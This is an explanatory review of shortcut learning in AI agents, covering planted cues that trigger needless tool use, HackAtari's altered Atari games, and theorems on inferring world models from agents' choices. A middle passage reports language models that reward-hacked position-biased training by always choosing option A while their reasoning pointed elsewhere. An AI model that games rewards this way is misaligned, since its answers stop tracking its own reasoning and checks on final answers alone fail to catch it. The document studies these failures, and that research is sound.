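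They gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the choices as P(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score(B) − score(A))). Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the object chosen more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Training had not required the agents to be so consistent about objects they had never seen together.

Shape usually mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the reverse in one maze, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The preference therefore seems to depend on the particular objects and training, so a designer cannot assume that an agent will favour shape or that it will favour colour.

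Brown and Young also found that preferences from the first stage of training persisted through the second. When the two targets shared a feature, swapping the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably. They built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history, though so far it covers only small networks choosing among coloured shapes. The persistence of early preferences still matters for language models, because they bring associations from earlier training to any cue an experimenter plants.

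### Tags that trigger a needless search

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, that could search the web or run Python code. The training set had 500 factual questions, which usually call for a search, and 500 maths problems, which usually call for code. The reward depended only on the final answer. In each run, they attached one cue, such as a label that looked like a web index entry, to every factual question. They then gave the model new maths problems, each with and without the cue, and counted how often it searched the web.

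| Cue attached to factual questions in training | Searches on DeepMath problems, with / without cue | Searches on GSM8K school maths, with / without cue |
|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | 22.6% / 2.7% | 40.1% / 0.9% |
| Instruction to put the answer between tags | 23.4% / 1.7% | 9.5% / 0.0% |
| "Reference" tag | 9.5% / 1.8% | 21.3% / 1.2% |

Adding a cue at test raised the search rate by at most 1.8 percentage points in models trained without one, so the planted link caused most of the increase in models trained with a cue. The web-index label lowered accuracy on the school problems only from 84.4% to 83.0%, so anyone who checked only the answers could easily have missed the needless searches. But the answer-tag instruction lowered accuracy more, from 93.4% to 81.6%.

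In the reverse experiment, Yang and colleagues attached code-like tags, such as the header of a Python notebook, to the maths problems. The tags did not make the model noticeably more likely to run code on factual questions. Their explanation is that a model must become good at using a tool before a cue can trigger its use. During training, accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on maths stayed between 45% and 50%.

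The cue's meaning also mattered. Attaching the code-like tags to factual questions instead raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points. The evidence that competence matters is weaker than the evidence that meaning does, because it comes from one task the model learned and one it didn't, and the two tasks differ in other ways. Each setting also had only one training run.

Yang and colleagues then weakened the link between the answer-tag instruction and factual questions. The instruction raised searches on DeepMath problems by 21.7 points when the link was perfect, by 11.7 points when it held 80% of the time, and not at all when it held 70% of the time. In CoinRun, exceptions in just 2% of levels made a large difference. The contrast may arise because an agent that runs past a moved coin usually loses the whole reward, while a model that searches needlessly loses none if it still answers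 correctly.

Yang and colleagues penalised needless searches by subtracting 0.5 from the reward for each tool call that another language model, GPT-5 Nano, judged unnecessary. Searches on maths problems then fell to 0.3% or less, with or without the cue. The trained model may have stopped associating the cue with searching, or it may have learned never to search on maths problems. A better test would use factual questions that it can answer from memory.

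### Randomising a cue or inverting it

An experimenter can separate a cue from the goal by *randomising* it, so that it carries no information, or by *inverting* it, so that it always points the wrong way. In a choice between two options, idealised agents would score as follows:

| Agent's rule | Cue as in training | Cue randomised | Cue inverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the mechanism that produces the reward | 100% | 100% | 100% |
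| Follows the cue | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Guesses whenever cue and goal disagree | 100% | 75% | 50% |

A randomised cue still points to the goal in half of the trials, so the randomised score is the average of the aligned and inverted scores. Inverting the cue gives a clearer signal from the same number of trials because the cue points away from the goal in every one. An experimenter who has randomised the cue can get the same information by looking only at the trials where it points away from the goal.

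Even then, the averages can be ambiguous. An agent that follows the cue half the time and the mechanism otherwise would score 75% and 50%, the same as the agent that guesses. The two agents are easier to tell apart when there are more options, because an agent misled by the cue always picks the option it indicates.

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained language models on four-option maths questions whose correct answer was always A, then tested them with the options shuffled. The small model Qwen2.5-1.5B scored about 26%, close to chance, and chose A about 99% of the time. After training on shuffled options, the same model scored about 67% and chose A about 33% of the time. Accuracy alone could not have shown whether the biased training had ruined the model's maths or taught it to choose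 A.

Some models could still do the maths. A judge model found that in 66% of cases, Qwen2.5-3B's written reasoning supported the right answer but the model chose a wrong option. A stricter check, which compared the final number in the reasoning with the correct one, found this in only 19% of cases, so the true rate is uncertain. After training on shuffled options, the rates were far lower, at 6% and 0%. Larger Qwen models mostly resisted the shortcut.

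Experimenters can also randomise a cue during training to check whether a shortcut comes from the correlation or from the cue itself. In *Of Chains and Gains*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models to rate image quality and added a text cue. When the text correlated with human ratings in training, the models could match those ratings more closely by relying on it, even if it had nothing to do with image quality. Models trained with the same text but without the correlation were unaffected.

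An inverted world can be hard to interpret if the change also makes it unfamiliar. In *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell (2026) trained networks to predict a world's next state from recordings of two agents who had to open a red door and then a blue one. They describe their test world, Anti-Causal Two-Door, as reversing the link between cue and outcome. They made it by swapping the states of the doors, so that the blue one was open and the red one shut, which should not happen in a task that requires opening the red door first.

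None of the networks predicted the doors well, but they differed in how well they predicted the state of the agents. A network that gave little weight to inputs without a detected causal link had an error of 0.03, against 2.37 for a network without this filter. The filter kept misleading information about the doors out of a prediction that did not need it, so the low error is not evidence that the network had learned how the doors work. The error also measures only predictions, so it does not show what an agent relying on the network would choose to do.

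Inversion has another drawback when agents can learn during the test. A reversed cue is still perfectly informative, so an agent could learn to do the opposite of what the cue suggests and return to a score of 100% without using the mechanism. Randomising the cue instead of reversing it prevents this.

### Did the agent make a mistake?

In standard CoinRun training, heading right and seeking the coin earn the same reward. One might object that the agent made no mistake, because nothing in its training favoured the coin. Langosco and colleagues accept much of this, saying that the training leaves the goal open and that misgeneralisation is unavoidable if the learning method's biases do not match what the designer wants. They call the choice of the yellow gem a failure only on the assumption that the designer wanted lines.

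The objection is a good reason not to blame the agent, but it doesn't change the finding. Whatever the designer intended, the reward comes from touching the coin, not from reaching the right-hand end. The test shows which of the two guides the agent, and therefore what it will do when the coin is somewhere else.

In other experiments, the shortcut persisted even though training favoured the goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' agents kept following the cue even when several percent of their training levels penalised it. The theorem about ordinary training implies that following a shortcut loses little reward when exceptions are rare. This explains why training may leave the shortcut in place, but the agents were still giving up reward they could have earned.

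Mishra and colleagues gave some of their biased models 200 further training steps with shuffled answer options, so that always choosing A no longer worked. Qwen2.5-3B largely recovered on maths, but two of the Qwen2.5-1.5B models still chose A about 84% of the time on 50 questions from other subjects.

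## Atari games made easier: HackAtari

An agent may fail in an altered world because it relied on a shortcut, or because the alteration made the task harder. People would also lose more often at a video game if the ball moved twice as fast, even if they understood the game. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* by making games easier, or at least no harder for people. An agent that has learned how the game works should then score about as well as before. If its score collapses, difficulty is a poor explanation.

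HackAtari is a collection of altered versions of games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. Reinforcement learning researchers have long used the original games as a standard test. The cues in those games come from the way professional developers wrote them for human players, whereas AI researchers planted the tags in the tool-use experiments.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

Pong is a simple form of table tennis. Each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, and scores when the other misses. The first to 21 points wins, so the final margin ranges from −21 to 21. The agent plays on the right against a built-in opponent.

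The shortcut arises, and the test exposes it, as follows:

1. The built-in opponent keeps its paddle level with the ball, with a small delay. The correlation between the two heights is above 0.99.
2. The agent has to bring its own paddle to the ball's height. It can read that height off the ball or off the opponent's paddle, and in the ordinary game the two readings nearly always agree.
3. The paddle may even be the better guide, because the ball flickers on the screen.
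4. The experimenter freezes the opponent's paddle from the moment it returns the ball until the agent hits the ball back. The ball flies as usual, but the paddle no longer indicates its height.

Freezing the opponent's paddle makes Pong no harder for the agent, and if anything easier, because the opponent starts moving late for the next shot. In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) tested this change on agents trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Agents trained on ordinary Pong won that game by 16.0 points on average, but lost by 12.6 when the opponent's paddle froze. Agents trained against the frozen paddle from the start won by 18.1, so PPO can learn to play the altered game well.

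Researchers first found the shortcut in agents whose reasoning people can read. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built agents that choose each move with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on named quantities such as the distance between two objects. The tree for Pong compared the vertical positions of the two paddles and made little use of the ball. When the team made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing, both the tree-based agents and ordinary neural networks fell to the level of random play.

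Deleting the opponent from the list of objects that the tree-based agent could use fixed the problem. Agents trained this way played well whether or not the opponent was visible. This also showed that the game is playable with an invisible opponent, so the other agents had not failed for lack of necessary information.

### Why heat maps did not reveal it

A common way to inspect a neural network is to make a heat map, which colours the parts of an image that most affect the network's output. On ordinary Pong, heat maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from an agent that watches the ball and aims past its opponent, so they gave no reason to suspect a shortcut.

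A heat map shows that an object matters, but not what the agent uses it for. An agent could match its paddle's height to the opponent's and still need the ball, for instance to tell when the ball will arrive. The map would highlight both objects, as it would for an agent that used them properly.

Such maps can also fit very different explanations. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) describes a strong Pong agent that seemed to attend to little besides its own paddle as the ball approached. The proposed explanation was that the ball and the opponent move so predictably that the agent hardly needs to watch them. That may be true of that agent, but a map can't confirm it. Changing the opponent's movement while leaving the ball alone tests the explanation directly.

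### Rewriting the console's memory

The source code of the Atari games is not openly available, so the experimenters could not edit the rules directly. They worked out which cells of the console's memory hold which facts about the game, and overwrote those cells while the game was running. They made some changes once, when a game started, but had to repeat others at every step because the game would otherwise have restored its own values.

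In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across ten lanes of traffic. One group of memory cells sets the colours of the cars and another sets their movement. Writing the same number into all the movement cells makes the cars travel side by side. Another variant stops the cars, so the chicken can cross safely. In Space Invaders, where the player shoots at descending aliens, one variant shifts the protective shields from their usual places and another removes them.

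Finding the right cell takes some testing of cause and effect. Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in both cell 21 and cell 50. Overwriting cell 21 moves the paddle, but overwriting cell 50 has no effect on the game, which doesn't use the new value and replaces it a step later. Freezing the opponent takes a little more programming. HackAtari compares the ball's position in successive steps, and whenever the ball is heading for the agent, it keeps resetting the opponent's paddle to the height at which it last hit the ball.

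This method can change only values stored in the game's memory. In the platform game Kangaroo, for example, the ladders' positions are fixed in the game's code, so HackAtari cannot move them.

### The 2025 study

HackAtari began in 2024 with 50 variations on 16 games and has grown to more than 224 variations on more than 33 games. For the 2025 study, Delfosse and colleagues selected 30 or 32 of them (the paper gives both numbers). Most either simplified the game or changed something, such as its colours, that should not affect a competent player. The agents, including some trained with PPO and some with another algorithm, IMPALA, learned only on the original games. Each then played 30 episodes of every version without further training, and the team combined the results of three training runs. For comparison, 128 people (134 elsewhere in the paper) played 15 of the games.

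People generally coped with the altered games, but most of the agents' scores dropped sharply. Delfosse and colleagues conclude that the agents consistently rely on shortcuts.

IMPALA, however, stayed above human level on average, even on the altered games. When the opponent froze in Pong, most agents did far worse, but IMPALA's average margin fell only from 9 to 6. Training on Pong therefore doesn't always produce the shortcut.

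An agent can rely on a shortcut and still score above human level, though, because many agents start so far ahead. The people in the 2024 experiment lost at Pong by 13.7 points on average in the ordinary game and by 12.2 against the frozen opponent, so the PPO agents' drop to −12.6 only brought them down to about the same level. The change in an agent's score is therefore more useful for detecting shortcuts than its rank against humans.

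Agents that receive a list of objects lost less performance on average than agents that work from pixels. But the score of one agent that received only the objects' coordinates fell from 19 to −20 in Pong when the opponent froze. The agent had every object's position but had not learned which object to follow.

### Does failing an easier game prove a shortcut?

The success of human players shows that a variant isn't hard for someone with human eyesight and experience, but it doesn't explain why a network fails. The network's training may not have included such images, and people know things that playing Pong can't teach, such as what a ladder is for.

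A better control is to train the same algorithm on the variant itself. The 2024 *HackAtari* paper did this with PPO, and also tested at least three people on each game. These are average scores:

| Variant | PPO trained and tested on original | PPO trained on original, tested on variant | PPO trained and tested on variant | People, original / variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent freezes | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 / −12.2 |
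| Space Invaders, no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 | 640 / 726 |
| Frostbite, ice floes stand still | 313 | 265 | 991 | 4,916 / 29,360 |
| Freeway, cars side by side | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 | 21.7 / 22.4 |
| Freeway, cars all one colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 / 29.3 |
| Boxing, only one arm works | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 / −12.8 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 / 12,200 |

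Space Invaders is easier for the learning algorithm without shields, since agents trained on that version outscored agents trained and tested on the original. Yet agents trained on the original scored lower without the shields than with them. This comparison rules out difficulty as the cause of the drop without relying on human players. Frostbite follows the same pattern, although its drop is small.

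Boxing with one arm did not make the game easier, because the human players did worse too. The agents' lower scores still show that their habits did not transfer, but an agent that understood boxing perfectly might also score less with one arm.

Kangaroo is more misleading. PPO agents scored 0 on the safer version even when they had trained on it, although the original agents' fall from 1,838 to 0 looks like the most complete failure in the table. According to the game's manual, a mother kangaroo has to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey. *HackAtari* estimates that punching monkeys earns about 4.5 times as many points, and the agents learned to do that. Removing the monkeys makes the rescue easier but also removes the points that the agents knew how to earn. People see ladders and climb them, but PPO starts with random moves and apparently never climbed far enough to discover that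 the rescue earns points. PPO also scored 0 on Donkey Kong without its rolling barrels, whichever version it had trained on.

The agents' failure in Kangaroo therefore reflects what the game rewarded and how the algorithm explores. Whether a change makes a game easier depends on the player's goal, and here the people and the agents had different goals.

### Failures caused by an unfamiliar input

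A network can also fail because of changes that don't affect the game. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, trimmed part of the empty border around the screen, which shifted the picture slightly without cutting off any of the action. A PPO agent that worked from pixels lost 88% of its performance. In another test, they shuffled the order in which a program listed the objects on the screen. Simple networks that took this list as input lost 85% to 93% of their performance.

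These agents relied on regularities that the experimenters broke, so in a broad sense they had learned shortcuts. But the failures show only that the networks had tied their responses to fixed positions on the screen or in a list, not that any agent was wrong about what moves the ball or earns points.

This objection applies most directly to variants that change colours. For example, the 25 altered versions of Breakout in *Combining Pre-Trained Models for Enhanced Feature Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) differ only in the colours of the paddle and the blocks. An agent that fails on some of them may depend on colour, but it could still have learned how the ball bounces.

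Even stopping the cars in Freeway gives the networks in the 2024 experiments a new kind of input. They receive the last four frames together, which lets them detect motion, so four frames of stationary cars are unfamiliar even though each frame on its own looks ordinary. Shifting the shields in Space Invaders is a more controlled change, because every object keeps its usual appearance and only the shields' position is new. An agent that fails there may have memorised where the shields are, or its network may handle any displaced object badly.

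Most of these objections don't apply to the frozen paddle in Pong. Every object looks normal and is in a place it often occupies, and the agent still scores by getting the ball past the opponent. PPO can master this variant when trained on it. The agent that received only coordinates also failed, so strange-looking pixels cannot be the whole explanation. The variant with an invisible opponent is weaker evidence, because it removes an object that was present throughout training.

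In ordinary Pong, a high ball hardly ever approaches the agent while the opponent's paddle is low, so an agent that misses may be confused by the new combination rather than following the opponent. As in the corridor, the direction of the mistakes would help distinguish the two. An agent that follows the opponent should move its paddle to the height where the opponent's is frozen, while a confused agent should miss in no particular direction. For agents that use a decision tree, the tree settles the question because it contains the comparison between the paddles.

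For networks that work from pixels, the final score is less conclusive. *HackAtari* describes agents as incapable of catching the ball once the opponent's behaviour changes, but a margin of −12.6 means the PPO agents still won about eight points a game. They may have used the ball some of the time, or the opponent's frozen paddle may sometimes have been at the right height by luck. An experimenter could find out by saving the game as the ball approaches, replaying from that point with the opponent's paddle set to several heights, and recording where the agent's paddle goes each time.

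### Results with newer agents

In October 2026, a team that included three of the 2025 study's authors published a follow-up, *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026). The team rewrote more than 45 Atari games from scratch so that experimenters can change any rule directly, including the position of Kangaroo's ladders. A game's full state, including its source of random numbers, is available at every step, so experimenters can easily save a game and branch from that point. The team trained PPO agents on 15 games and tested them on altered versions. Scores fell on most of these versions, including simplified ones, and in several games they fell even when only the objects' appearance changed.

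This extends the earlier result to rewritten games and a wider range of changes, but it isn't an independent replication. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues also accept that some modifications change the goal or the best strategy, so a drop in score is ambiguous. They recommend reporting changes to appearance, rules and rewards separately, and separating simplifications from harder variants.

A study from the same month points in a different direction. Besides shifting the picture, Derstroff and colleagues tested their agents on HackAtari variants of ten games and measured how much of their performance they retained:

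ρ = (r_var − r_min) / (r_org − r_min)

Here r_org is the agent's score in the original game, r_var its score in the variant, and r_min the lowest possible score. Two kinds of agent lost 30% and 62% when they received objects' positions on the screen, but only 4% and 7% when they received positions relative to the player. The PPO agent that worked from pixels also lost only 7%, far less than one would expect from the 2025 study.

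The choice of variants and the way the results were combined may each explain some of the difference. Derstroff and colleagues report the average of the middle half of their results. Because this leaves out the lowest quarter, an agent's performance could collapse completely in two of ten equally weighted games without affecting the average.

The choice of r_min can also make a loss look small. In Boxing, the worst possible score is −100, so the one-armed PPO agents' fall from 90.9 to 1.9 counts as retaining 53% of their performance. Measured from random play's score of −10.8, they retained about 12%. A single average over many games is a poor way to look for failures, though neither calculation proves that failures are hidden in the 7% figure. Results for games such as Pong, where the experimenters know which cue they have broken, should be reported separately.

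Relative positions also help more because of what the agent receives as input than because of what it learns. If an agent receives only the distance from itself to each object, shifting the whole scene leaves its input unchanged, so it cannot fail that test. A designer who knows which regularity is irrelevant can hide it from the agent, as the designers of the tree-based Pong agents did when they deleted the opponent, but this doesn't help with shortcuts nobody has noticed.

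Each of these agents learned one game from scratch. Their failures are weak evidence about models with broad prior training, which might bring outside knowledge to a changed game, as people do. *JAXtari* proposes using its games to test this with models that combine language and vision.

Some newer Atari agents learn a *world model*, a network that predicts how the game will respond to each action, and practise inside it. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined five such agents and found visible mistakes in all of their world models. In some predicted sequences the ball vanished, and in others it reversed direction for no reason.

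The team then froze each world model and trained a new agent entirely inside it. In one system, STORM, the original agent had won real Pong by an average of 18.7 points, but the new agent lost every game 21–0. In another, DIAMOND, the average margin fell from 19.7 points to −9.6. Each comparison used only one training run of the original agent, but the gaps are large. Evidently, an agent can win at Pong even when its world model is too poor to train another agent to play well. Lu and colleagues did not freeze the opponent's paddle, so their results don't show whether these agents were also following it.

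## What success across many altered worlds proves about an agent's model of the world

An agent that wins at ordinary Pong with a poor world model should find winning harder if experimenters keep altering the game in new ways. Each altered game that the agent still wins rules out some shortcuts, and enough wins might rule out all of them. Two theorems by researchers at Google DeepMind make this idea precise. Both assume that the agent does nearly as well as possible in a very large set of situations, and both show how someone who sees only the agent's choices could work out the rules of its world.

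### The theorem about interventions

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes one decision, whose payoff depends on the state of the world. Before the agent decides, an experimenter intervenes on the world and tells the agent what the intervention is. The agent's regret, δ, is again the gap between its average payoff and the best policy's, with both now measured in the altered world.

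The experimenter can use any *local intervention*, which changes a variable in a way that doesn't depend on the others, for example by fixing its value, adding a constant or swapping yes and no. The experimenter can also pick randomly among several interventions, which is called a mixture.

If an agent has zero regret under every such mixture, its choices determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for every variable that can affect the payoff. If its regret is never more than δ, its choices determine an approximate model. The errors in the model's probabilities shrink in proportion to δ as δ approaches zero. The approximate graph may lack arrows for weak effects, but it contains no false ones. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that a good causal model is enough to find a low-regret policy for any of these shifts.

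The theorem has two main conditions. The decision must not influence anything else the payoff depends on, and the best decision must depend on how the world works, since otherwise the agent could ignore the world. Even then, the result holds for "almost all" worlds rather than all. For example, if a variable changes the payoff's spread but not its average, the best decision never depends on that variable, so the agent's choices give no information about it.

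### Finding the switching point

The corridor meets both conditions, because walking does not move the lever or the door, and whether walking pays depends on how often the door is open. Suppose an analyst knows the payoffs but not p, the probability that the door is open when somebody holds the lever down. The analyst hides the lever and the lamp from the agent, so that it has to decide from the description of the intervention alone. The proof then works like this:

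1. The analyst announces do(Lever = 1). Walking earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average, and waiting earns nothing. The agent walks.
2. The analyst looks for an intervention that makes the other choice better. Shutting the door by hand, do(Door = 0), is one, since walking then loses a point.
3. The analyst announces a mixture, in which somebody holds the lever down with probability q and otherwise shuts the door. Walking now earns q(2p − 1) − (1 − q) = 2pq − 1.
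4. The analyst varies q. The agent waits when q is low, walks when q is high, and switches where the two choices are equally good, at 2pq = 1.
5. The analyst solves for the unknown: p = 1/(2q). If the agent switches at q = 0.556, then p = 0.9.

With the lever held up, the agent prefers to wait, so the analyst mixes that intervention with one that opens the door. The switching point is then q = 1/(2(1 − p)). The agent switches at 0.5, which gives p = 0. For the lamp, it switches at 0.909 whether the lamp is on or off, so p = 0.45 in both cases. The analyst can conclude, without ever seeing the door, that the lever affects it and the lamp does not.

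The full proof does this for one variable at a time and uses the probabilities it has already recovered to calculate the next. (In the paper's own worked example, the text puts the two decisions on the wrong sides of the switching point, but the formula is right.)

If the agent is imperfect, its switching point gives only a range for p. An agent that may give up as much as 0.1 points could switch anywhere between q = 0.5 and q = 0.611 with the lever down, so the estimate of p could be anything from 0.82 to 1. With the lever up, it could be anything from 0 to 0.09. These ranges are far apart, so the analyst would still find the lever's effect. But with the lamp on, the estimate could be anything from 0.39 to 0.5, so the analyst would miss a lamp effect of a few percentage points.

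Richens and Everitt tried the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated worlds, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables, one of which affected the other. The procedure had to infer the direction of the effect and the probabilities from the agent's decisions alone. When the agent's regret could reach 30% of the payoff difference between its two options before any intervention, the procedure still found the right direction in about 90% of worlds, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

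This experiment used a program in place of trained agents. The program calculated the best decision from the true model, and chose at random whenever the worse decision was within the permitted regret. The result shows that the recovery procedure works even when agents sometimes make the worse decision, but not whether training produces agents that meet the theorem's condition.

### How far real tests fall short of the condition

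The agent that walks when the lever is down passes the coin-toss test perfectly, but it does not meet the theorem's condition, because separating the lever from the lamp is only one of the interventions it would have to handle. If the experimenter holds the lever down, shuts the door by hand and tells the agent about both, it still walks and loses a point.

The theorem assumes low regret under every mixture of interventions on every relevant variable, and no test of a trained agent comes close to covering them all. The altered Atari games number a few hundred. An analyst could recover the causal model from fewer mixtures, since each unknown probability requires only one switching point. But a variable with ten yes-or-no causes has 1,024 such probabilities, one for each combination of the causes' values. Richens and Everitt expect an agent robust to fewer shifts to reveal part of the causal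 model, which seems likely, but they do not prove it.

Richens and Everitt defend telling the agent about the intervention by arguing that this only makes its task easier. An agent that succeeds without being told could also succeed when told, by ignoring the message, so any knowledge required for the easier task is also required for the harder one.

The logic is sound, but an agent that isn't told how its world has changed can seldom meet the condition. Suppose somebody raises the chance that the corridor's door jams from 10% to 90% without telling the agent. With the lever down, walking is worth 0.8 points in the old world and −0.8 in the new one, and the two look identical until the agent has walked. Whatever policy it uses in its first round, it will fall short of the best policy by at least 0.2 points a round on average in one of the two worlds, so it can't have low regret in both, however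 well it understands levers and doors.

Nobody told the Atari and T-maze agents what had changed, so they may have had more causal knowledge than one would infer from their scores. They also couldn't have understood such a message. Language models can, so an experimenter could run something close to the theorem's test on them by describing each intervention in words and varying the odds.

The theorem also implies that if the training data fit two different causal graphs, no training method can guarantee low regret under all the shifts, because it would have to identify the right graph from data that fit both. For example, an agent trained only on ordinary rounds in the corridor needs luck or outside knowledge about levers to do well once somebody separates the lever from the lamp.

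### Agents that can reach many-step goals

The 2024 theorem excludes agents whose actions change the state of the world, as most agents' actions do. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for such agents, varying the goal instead of the world. The result assumes that the agent sees the complete state, that there are finitely many states and at least two actions, that the rules never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other.

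A goal in this setting is a sequence of steps, such as "reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", or a choice between such sequences. A goal's depth is its number of steps. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is the agent's *failure rate*.

The proof asks the agent either-or questions. Imagine a lever that opens a door with probability 0.9 and springs back after each pull, while the door swings shut. The agent gets a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

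- make one particular first move, then pull the lever ten times and have the door open at most k times;
- make a different first move, then pull the lever ten times and have the door open more than k times.

The agent can't influence how often the door opens, so it should choose the more likely count, and its first move shows which one it has chosen. The analyst raises k one step at a time. The chance of at most eight openings is 0.26, and the chance of at most nine is 0.65, so a perfect agent switches at k = 9. The analyst then estimates the chance that a pull opens the door as (9 − 0.5)/10 = 0.85. With a hundred pulls, the switch comes at k = 90 and the estimate is 0.895.

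As with the mixtures of interventions, the analyst is in effect offering bets at different odds to find out what probability the agent's behaviour implies. The method works even for imperfect agents. With ten pulls, an agent with a failure rate of 0.4 still has to switch at k = 9, because the wrong choice on either side of that point would give it a failure rate above 0.4.

In general, the error in the recovered probability P satisfies

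|estimate − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

A test with ten pulls has depth 21, because each pull takes two steps and the first move adds one. With P = 0.9 and a failure rate of 0.4, the bound is 0.12 for ten pulls and 0.04 for a hundred, so longer goals can make up for a high failure rate. Rare events are an exception. For an event with a 1% probability, a perfect agent tested with ten trials has a bound of 0.03, three times that probability, so the agent might not have learned that the event is possible.

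Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent pursues only one-step goals, its choices can't be used to narrow down any transition probability, even if the agent is perfect. Its choice shows that an action is at least as likely to work as the others, but not how likely. Any choice would also be optimal in a world where all actions have the same effects, whatever the probabilities of those effects. An agent can therefore be flawless at immediate goals without having learned how its world behaves.

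To test the recovery procedure, Richens and colleagues generated a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent learned from a random walk of between 500 and 10,000 steps. The procedure then estimated the transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone. These are its average errors, over ten agents for each length of walk:

| Steps of experience | Goals up to depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
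|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition, but the estimates were still good for agents with enough experience. For agents with little experience, longer goals hardly improved the estimates, presumably because the procedure was recovering those agents' own incorrect models of the world.

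Each agent had that picture by design, because it estimated the transition probabilities from its random walk and planned with them. The experiment shows that an analyst can recover a model from an agent's choices when the agent has one. Recovering an accurate model from an agent that nobody had built to contain one would be more surprising and more informative.

Transition probabilities also contain less information than a full causal model. If a lever and a lamp always change in the same time step, the transition probabilities show that they change together but not whether either causes the other to change. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent needs strictly more causal knowledge to cope with altered worlds than to cope with new goals in the same world.

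### Certifying a model one transition at a time

The 2025 theorem assumes that one failure rate applies to every goal, but small weaknesses compound over long goals. An agent that performs a step 99% as well as possible, and must perform it 300 times in a row, succeeds only about 5% as often as the best agent. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. If an agent's policy is deterministic, depends only on the current state and the goal, and is less than perfect, then for any failure rate below 1, the agent will exceed that rate on some long enough goal.

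They therefore ask which parts of the world an agent models well. For each transition, they construct goals whose best possible chance of success depends on that transition's probability and nothing else. Their either-or question is narrower than the one in the 2025 proof: should the door open exactly r times in n pulls, or exactly r + 1 times? The two counts are equally likely when the door opens with probability (r + 1)/(n + 1), so the agent's answers place the probability between two neighbouring points on a scale of n + 1 steps. If the true value lies in the range that the answers imply, the transition gets a certificate, and the error is at most

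1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

for any failure rate δ below one half. At n = 100, Lu, Wu and colleagues report a bound of 0.67%, against 5.31% from the 2025 formula. The comparison flatters the new method somewhat. Richens and colleagues also give a sharper estimate for nearly perfect agents, and for a perfect agent that one shrinks in proportion to 1/n too.

To issue the certificate, the tester must already know the true probability or have a good estimate of it. That is no obstacle in a simulator, but it means testers can use the method to audit an agent in a world whose rules they know, not to learn about an unfamiliar world from a capable agent.

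Lu, Wu and colleagues showed the audit's usefulness in a maze with 625 cells, where they put a key and a door at certified transitions and a pen and paper at uncertified ones. The agent fetched the key and reached the door by nearly the shortest route, but it often got stuck in loops on its way to write on the paper. This agent, too, planned with a model it had built from random walks.

A missing certificate is harder to interpret, because the agent may know the transition well but plan badly. Behaviour alone can't show whether the planning or the model is at fault. Lu, Wu and colleagues prove that when an agent performs poorly on a set of goals, an analyst can always construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour would look competent.

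### A model in the choices or a model in the agent

Both DeepMind theorems show that an agent's policy determines a model, but not that the agent itself has computed that model. Someone who knows some astronomy can work out a place's latitude from a year's table of its sunrise and sunset times, but people can follow the table without having heard of latitude. Similarly, an agent that had simply stored the best decision for every intervention would satisfy the conditions of the 2024 theorem, and an analyst could extract a causal model from its choices even though the agent never computed one.

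Richens and colleagues accept this. They say their theorem proves that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan, and they make no claim about what the agent knows. But the titles of the two papers, and phrases such as "must have learned", suggest a stronger claim.

One reasonable argument for closing the gap is that no finite agent can store a separate answer for every mixture of interventions, or for every goal of depth 200. As the demands become more varied, it becomes more efficient to keep something like a model and compute the answers from it. I would expect any agent that came close to meeting the theorems' conditions to do this, but this is an argument about efficiency and not part of either proof.

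Agents that meet only a small part of those conditions may or may not have models of the world, so experimenters have to look for them directly. Some ask language models for a world's causal graph and compare it with the true one. Others study what a trained network does with a new task, or compare its predictions with those of a program that can only memorize.

### Orbits predicted without Newton's law

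In the early seventeenth century Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance, and the same law answered many other questions. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a neural network that predicts orbits has learned Newton's law.

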